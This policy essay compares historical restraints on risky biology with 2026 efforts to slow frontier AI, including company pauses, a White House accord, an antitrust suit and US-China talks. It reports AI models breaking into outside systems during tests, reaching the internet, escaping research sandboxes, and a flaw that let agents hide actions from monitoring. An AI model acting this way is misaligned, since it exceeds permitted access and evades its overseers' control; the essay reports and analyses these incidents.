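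*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie's series of CBW Events reports on the latest talks, takes a more favorable view of the convention. It gives the convention a major share of the credit for the fact that biological weapons have not become as widespread as many people feared. Another reason is that these weapons are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them. The convention probably did most to restrain governments that saw little use for such weapons, and it failed to restrain a superpower that wanted them.

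Doubts about compliance have also lasted for decades. The US State Department says China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and that nobody ever verified its dismantling (The Washington Times, 2025). China denies having had one.

From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would fail to detect cheating while exposing secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. This was the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, and biology makes it especially hard because the same tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a government that destroys its stock can grow another from a single vial.

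The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, does have inspectors. It lists dangerous chemicals and the quantities that factories must declare, and the chemical industry helped to design the inspections. By July 2023 its members had destroyed, under supervision, all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors have been less able to stop determined violators such as Syria, which joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. In 2022 the United States found that Syria, Russia, Iran and Myanmar had failed to meet their obligations (Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). Members can demand an inspection of a suspected site at short notice, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Stricker (2026), of the American think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, wants inspections of suspect Russian sites,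 with collective penalties if Russia refuses.

Efforts to strengthen the biological convention resumed in 2022, when its members set up a working group. Any member can block the group's report. By late August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, and one session remained, on 7–11 December. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in recent sessions. In August, the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" verification, although the group's mandate includes possible legally binding measures. The remaining disputes include trade sanctions, funding and how far decisions should require unanimity.

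The draft would set up one body to review new science and another to help members share technology, but it would leave verification to a further group, so even a complete agreement would not start inspections. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" if the December session fails.

### Withholding money from dangerous research

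Funders can restrain researchers more directly than diplomats can, but only the researchers they fund. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the disputed kind can make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case review.

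The pause did not cover privately funded research, and people could disagree about which experiments its definition included. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not apply to experiments it was funding in Wuhan on hybrid bat coronaviruses, a decision critics still attack.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and asked for a new policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The policy came in July 2026, more than ten months late. While it was overdue, Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

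The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for work that would, for example, make a pathogen more transmissible or help it evade vaccines, if the consequences for society could be severe. An independent body must review borderline projects. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces rules based on a list of pathogens with a judgement about consequences. This makes the policy harder to evade by using an unlisted organism, but leaves more room for disputes like the one over Wuhan.

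Violators of the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Universities that take federal money must also report dangerous research paid for by others. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require a new law. The policy also generally allows researchers to design new biological agents on a computer, as long as they don't make them.

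### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Such changes affect the germline, the cells that pass genes on to later generations. Berg and Singer had written in 1995 that nobody should consider germline editing without clear medical benefit and assurance of complete safety, and an international summit had called it irresponsible in 2015. He Jiankui went ahead despite these warnings and kept the work secret until after the pregnancy.

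Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. Berg joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in calling for a global moratorium, but governments never agreed on one. Restraint still depends on national laws and professional disapproval, and his project produced the only publicly confirmed births from edited embryos. Commercial interest has grown since, and by 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

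### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024 an international group of 38 researchers warned that such bacteria might escape many immune defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). Nobody could yet make one, and the researchers thought it would probably take at least another decade.

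Researchers involved in the warning write in Think Global Health that they know of no scientist still trying to create mirror life. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar and signed a statement opposing its creation unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on misuse. The new American policy forbids federal funding for making mirror organisms.

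One immunologist quoted by AAI (2025), the news site of the American Association of Immunologists, thought the scientists who issued the warning had paid too little attention to how the immune system might respond and to the drugs that might help.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers mirror life easier to stop than nuclear weapons were, because nobody has built it, its benefits look small, and leading scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere broadly agree about the danger. Scientists have stopped trying to create it, but laboratories continue to develop the parts because mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs, and this work is making mirror life easier to create. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life was growing, and that laboratories had made enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic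 material.

### What AI has in common with these cases

| Case | Military value | Commercial value | Able to do it | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Possible, but not discussed | Almost none yet | Few laboratories | Usually, through publication |
| Biological weapons | High to Soviet leaders, low to most others | None | Many states | Rarely, without an informant |
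| Gain-of-function research | Some | Small | Specialised laboratories | Often, through publication |
| Gene-edited babies | None | Growing | Many laboratories and clinics | Only if someone reveals the birth |
| Mirror bacteria | Uncertain | Small, except for the parts | Nobody yet | Perhaps, from early research |

Scientists restrained themselves most successfully when the forbidden work was narrow, offered little profit and would have been hard to publish without being found out. Funders strengthened that restraint because researchers needed their money. The Biological Weapons Convention discouraged many states from seeking such weapons, but disapproval did not stop a government that valued them and could hide the work.

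None of these successes came under the pressure that AI developers face. Recombinant DNA also turned out to be much safer than the signatories had feared, so nobody knows whether the rules would have contained a serious hazard.

Frontier AI has few developers, as recombinant DNA did, and their leaders know one another. But their money comes mainly from investors and customers who want faster progress, and armed forces and companies value the results. Companies may also use the most capable models internally for months before anyone outside hears of them.

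No funder has the hold over AI companies that NIH had over molecular biologists. The closest equivalent is control over chips and large data centres, which every frontier developer needs. A government could attach safety conditions to their use, as NIH attached conditions to its grants. The suppliers would be less willing to cooperate than NIH was, since they earn more when developers buy more.

AI also lacks an equivalent of the weakened bacteria, which let biologists resume work within months because an escaped organism would probably die. An AI developer can isolate a model from the internet, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that isolation can fail. A weaker model is also less useful for the research and products that developers want.

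The cases also differ in how much damage one violation could do. He Jiankui's experiment harmed the cause of restraint and may have harmed three children, but it did not endanger everyone else. One escaped mirror bacterium could endanger everyone, and advocates of a halt believe one superintelligence could too. They would therefore need a ban that was almost never broken, on a technology far more profitable than mirror life.

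A narrower request would be closer to the one that worked in 1974, when Berg's group asked colleagues to defer two kinds of experiment while the rest of the field continued. AI developers could similarly agree not to let a model design its successor without human help, while still selling and improving their products. But they would be giving up something much more valuable than Berg's colleagues did, and the forbidden work, unlike an unpublished experiment in 1974, would benefit a developer even if it stayed secret.

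## Whether companies hold back when rivals may not

The biologists of 1974 lost little by waiting, but an AI company that waits may lose customers, staff and research time to its rivals. In 2022 Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was, as Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic thus avoided starting a commercial race, but OpenAI started one that November by releasing ChatGPT. Claude reached the public in March 2023.

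### Early promises and the one Anthropic dropped

In 2023 fifteen American companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to The White House (2024). They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and share information about risks, but none promised to slow down.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to set limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. But each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether it had exceeded them.

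Anthropic had already made a more specific pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

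Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour as its reason, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Fudan University summarises a similar argument for pausing only if well-funded laboratories in several countries stop together and can check on one another.

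Critics saw the change as proof that a company keeps a safety promise only until it becomes expensive. Transformer called its article on the new policy *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the policy, told TIME he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument is sound for a company acting alone in a prisoner's dilemma. But the new condition would seldom be met, because American frontier companies are usually too close together for any of them to have a clear lead. If every developer adopted the same policy, they could all agree that the danger was serious and still continue development.

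### What the companies held back in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI and Anthropic then held back several kinds of work:

| Announced | Company | What it held back | Reason | End |
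|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous at hacking | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments, and outside tests of hacking skill | Security and alignment, after its models' break-ins | After several weeks |
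| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | A model in training reached the internet | 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | No set date |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | January at the earliest |

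OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and applied only to the latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for either. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra six days later.

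The safeguards may burden OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff are supposed to pause the work if the system raises its highest alarm and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI could therefore stop particular projects often without ever announcing another general pause.

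OpenAI has also ended its September pause, resuming training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that gave models even limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. The pause was evidently long enough for OpenAI to find and repair serious faults.

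Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October, so OpenAI had been training again for three weeks before it told the public. A day earlier, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

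Anthropic's November delay is different because no incident prompted it. Amodei writes that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for its model weights before training the next generation (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei admits it will make up for some of the lost time.

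Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had released two models on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, so customers may not notice the pause for some time.

Six weeks is half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival. But METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic kept up that speed for a year but lost six weeks, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it would have in about 92 weeks at the earlier speed.

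### Whether rivals slowed down or gained

There is little sign that one company's pause slowed its rivals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google employee Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

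These releases show only that rivals kept selling new products while OpenAI held one back. Google may have gained customers as a result, but release dates cannot establish that. They also don't show that anyone sped up to exploit a pause, since the companies must have started work on the models long before. It is too soon to see any response to Anthropic's six-week delay. OpenAI's first reaction, a few hours after Amodei's essay, was to propose limits for the whole industry rather than a delay of its own.

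Companies have copied less burdensome forms of caution. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, as Amodei's "race to the top" would predict. But admitting an evaluator means giving up some privacy and staff time, whereas a delay gives competitors a chance to overtake the company.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, WPXI reports, less than two weeks after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion. One day's trading is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price. Still, the rise makes it harder for executives to claim that shareholders would never tolerate a short delay.

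### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including to make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, as will an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

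According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

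Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates, which CNA (2026) reports:

| By | What the companies will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they will monitor models for unexpected access to computer systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

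The dates make it easier to see whether a company has acted, but they are less useful for judging whether it has done enough, because the standards are internal and each company can choose how strict to be. The board committees are supposed to hold their first review by the day the standards are due, so there may be little experience with the standards for them to review.

None of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or to stop training if the auditor finds a serious fault. A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment but no fine. Existing laws might help a little. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about their practices, and public companies can be liable for misleading investors. But a promise of "robust" controls is so vague that it would be hard to prove false.

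The accord does nothing by itself to slow the race, but it could still lead to stronger measures. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, and a legislature could more easily require audits that the leading companies already undergo.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law generally lets a company decide for itself how fast to develop its products, but it restricts agreements between competitors. Companies that lose a private antitrust suit may have to pay three times the harm they caused. The law therefore allows OpenAI to pause alone, though the company might be more willing to pause if Google did too.

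On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paid subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paid subscribers nationwide, and argue that a slower race would give those customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

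The plaintiffs object to competitors replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object if each company slows down for its own reasons, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. As evidence of an agreement, they point out that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite an open letter that employees of several AI companies had signed in July.

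A person can approve of an idea without agreeing to carry it out. Courts usually require more than similar behaviour by competitors to find an agreement, and the companies' later releases suggest that any agreement had little effect. Amodei had also written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety, which suggests he did not think he had made a deal. The plaintiffs can reply that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption to start work. But the work he offered to start was giving others confidence in OpenAI's safety, and he did not mention a slower pace.

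Huamani's account dates from the day after the filing, when none of the companies had responded to a request for comment. Defendants in such cases usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint, and a ruling on that request can take many months. Until then, the companies' lawyers have a reason to advise against talking to rivals about speed.

Two older cases give some idea of the antitrust risk. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting it, but the case shows that the government can treat an agreement to slow innovation as an antitrust violation. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held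 that competitors cannot defend such an agreement by claiming that competition is dangerous. An AI company that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing was too dangerous would be making a similar argument.

Courts have been more tolerant of technical standards, especially when experts set them through a fair and open process. An agreement on how to test a model for hacking skill would therefore be much safer legally than an agreement to wait 90 days before training the next one. The version of *Coordinated Pausing* in which developers hire the same auditor and all stop if one model fails would be closer to the agreement to wait. A company also takes a greater legal risk by publicly offering to slow down if its rivals do the same than by slowing down unconditionally, even though players in a stag hunt need that kind of conditional offer.

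To reduce the problem, the Justice Department could review a proposed agreement and say whether it currently intends to sue, but its answer wouldn't bind customers or other private plaintiffs. The president's support for the accord doesn't give the companies general immunity either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, which argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise prices. The Defense Production Act does protect some voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises, but Congress wrote it to help industry produce more for national defence, so it would be an awkward basis for a slowdown.

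Congress could pass a narrow exemption for safety agreements. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei wants exemptions of this kind. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would support one, because he thinks the largest companies would use it to stifle competition. That danger is real, because companies discussing when it is safe to release a model would also learn about each other's plans, and could use the talks to avoid competing on price or to keep out newcomers.

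A law that required every developer to wait would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree with one another. They can also lobby for such a law together, since antitrust law protects joint appeals to the government. Companies that want a slowdown therefore have good reason to seek legislation.

### How much restraint the pauses show

The companies' defenders can point to real sacrifices. OpenAI gave up a planned release and stopped its most important training twice in two months. Anthropic delayed its next model when competitors were only months behind. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argues that this is more than a delay because Anthropic moved so many researchers out of capabilities work. A company that only wanted good publicity could have given up less.

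Sceptics can answer that the stops were short and partial, and that each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. OpenAI's two general pauses totalled 25 days. During the first, the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). New risks can justify new rules, but an outside regulator would be less free than the company to change them just as a model approached the limit.

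A pause can also benefit the company that makes it. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so it might stop to repair its systems even if it cared nothing about the wider danger. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes does not, and is sometimes constrained in ways outsiders cannot easily see. The August and September pauses followed incidents that either company would have had to deal with anyway. The pauses are good evidence that AI companies will stop to fix a known fault, but weaker evidence that they will give up an advantage to prevent a disaster that has not happened.

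Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because no incident forced it. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay is due to caution and how much to ordinary problems with a large project. The timing also helped Anthropic present itself to lawmakers and new shareholders as the responsible company.

That benefit somewhat supports the charge of regulatory capture. UA.News reports that an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the company's draft bill after it leaked in October. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge because capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly. The pauses also fit the charge poorly, since a company doesn't keep out start-ups by delaying its own models.

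Before February 2026, Anthropic had a firm pledge to pause but never announced a pause under it. After replacing the pledge with a weaker policy, it delayed a model. Its written commitments have therefore been a poor guide to its conduct. In this case it did more than it had promised, but it could also abandon its policy, so a rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely on that policy to predict what Anthropic will do next year.

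Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. If a rival has released a much better model by January, Anthropic still waits, and its embedded evaluators confirm what remains unfinished, that would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks.

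## Whether Washington and Beijing will accept limits

A law that made American developers wait would not bind Chinese ones. By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about dangerous incidents, but neither had agreed to limit what its own developers build.

### What they agreed before 2026

The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to study the risks together, but the declaration did not restrict any models.

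Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI, and their diplomats and security officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), the Chinese side wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American "restrictions and suppression". The talks produced no joint commitments, and no second round followed while Biden was in office.

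In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022. The commitment was easier to make than a limit on AI models, because neither government was known to want a computer that could start a nuclear war. Biden and Xi did not arrange a way to check each other's command systems, but both governments published the commitment, so each can cite it to the other.

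Governments then lost interest in safety agreements. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes a shift towards innovation and national competition. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a general declaration on AI that the United States and Britain rejected.

### Two accounts of one summit

Trump and Xi revived the official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry says that officials held their "first dialogue" on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), though the Chinese government had also called the Geneva meeting the first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, now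 also handle AI. The AI talks therefore have powerful sponsors, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them.

During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and each published its own account. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. China's account appears in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a Foreign Ministry statement in Mint, and the ministry spokesman's remarks in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

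| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super intelligence" (SI), a term both leaders agreed to use | Artificial intelligence, though China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Wider purpose | Must not "drift toward global governance" | An "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, with a central role for the UN |

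The difference in names matters little for now, but it could cause confusion in a treaty that limited superintelligence in the narrower sense. The disagreement about purpose is more serious, because Beijing hopes the talks will lead towards a kind of international governance that Washington says must never come out of them.

Vague language helped both leaders call the May summit a success. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) found "mutually useful ambiguity" in their accounts of it. A limit on AI would be much harder to keep vague, because inspectors would have to know what to look for.

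### What happened in November

Bessent described American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they would keep competing and should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Shared tests would be useful groundwork for a cap, but they would not oblige either government to stop a model that fails.

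Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. In Xinhua's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions.

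Bessent's description leaves the scope unclear. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target, while "major military actions" might include only the order to begin an attack. He also did not explain what counts as involvement. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved, but may have little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions. He fears that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

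The Shenzhen understanding would cover more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but so far only American officials have described it. It would limit how armed forces use AI but leave companies free to make AI more capable.

On 20 November, Trump made the broader claim that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not specify what these would be or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference, he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins."

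Neither government appears to have announced a November round of the dialogue. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced the first meeting of a new trade council the day after it took place on 13 November (Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council* (2026)). AI officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November round. If there was a separate meeting, neither side has published a result.

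### What the incident channel could do

The channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent shuts down a hospital's computers in China. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them, and a message from Washington could help.

The message would have to contain more than a denial, because an attacker would also claim it was an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance it was an accident. If an attacker would send the same denial, the message should not change that estimate. But if the Americans also explain how to stop the agent, and an attacker would reveal that only one time in ten, the estimate should rise to about 71%.

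To send such a message, the American government would first have to find out what had happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California already requires large developers to report some incidents, but to a state office. Even when required to report, companies cannot report what they have not noticed. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's later report. If the target had been Chinese, Washington could not have given a reliable answer in those four days.

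The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report. The White House has not defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Triolo suggests a report whenever an autonomous agent breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which did little damage, would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not the one Chan expects. A low threshold would give earlier warnings but also produce many reports of minor incidents and reveal more about each country's models.

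Secrecy is a problem even in a serious case. An explanation of how the agent got into the hospital's network might reveal an unknown software flaw that American intelligence agencies would like to keep for themselves. It might also show Chinese developers what the model can do. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension if the two sides protect sensitive information well enough. One way to protect it would be for a small technical staff in each country to exchange only what the other needs to contain the damage.

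China has resisted such arrangements before. Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* that her Chinese counterparts refused to discuss hotlines or rules for encounters at sea. They wanted concessions on matters such as Taiwan in return, and argued that safety measures would encourage the United States to take more risks. Beijing's acceptance of an AI channel is therefore a real change. But officials have to use the channel in a crisis, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

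The channel would not limit how fast either country develops AI, because the agreement requires them to act only after an incident. The channel could even make racing slightly more comfortable, which was the Chinese objection to Flournoy's proposals.

### Why neither government wants to slow down

VOA reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it. Bessent, who puts more weight on security, told CNBC that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and in June he said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead (Senator Jim Banks's office's *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026)).

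Bessent's argument is strong against an American slowdown that China does not join, and against a cap that would let China catch up. It is weaker against a rule that slows both countries equally, since the United States would stay ahead. To reject such a rule, he would have to argue that China would cheat or that Americans would lose too much by waiting.

China objects to other countries slowing it down. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes groups of countries that obstruct others' progress. A government with that view would see a freeze at current levels as a way to make the American lead permanent. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit,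 signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). His view gained some support when Washington let a new restriction on China's access to chips take effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

Talking without agreeing to limits may suit Xi. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Xi's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Continued talks help preserve the trade truce while Chinese companies develop their own chips. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He points out that the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

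Washington and Beijing both say that AI should stay under human control, but neither has promised the other that it would stop a developer who could not guarantee this.

### China's global plans and the United Nations

In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). China's open-weight models and its help with infrastructure appeal to governments that cannot train a frontier model.

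Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, regards the Chinese plan as self-interested. He argues that Beijing uses bodies such as the UN to promote Chinese standards and companies, and that Washington's AI diplomacy is just as self-interested. The plan supports safety in general terms, but its emphasis on wider access and development makes it a poor basis for slowing the leading laboratories.

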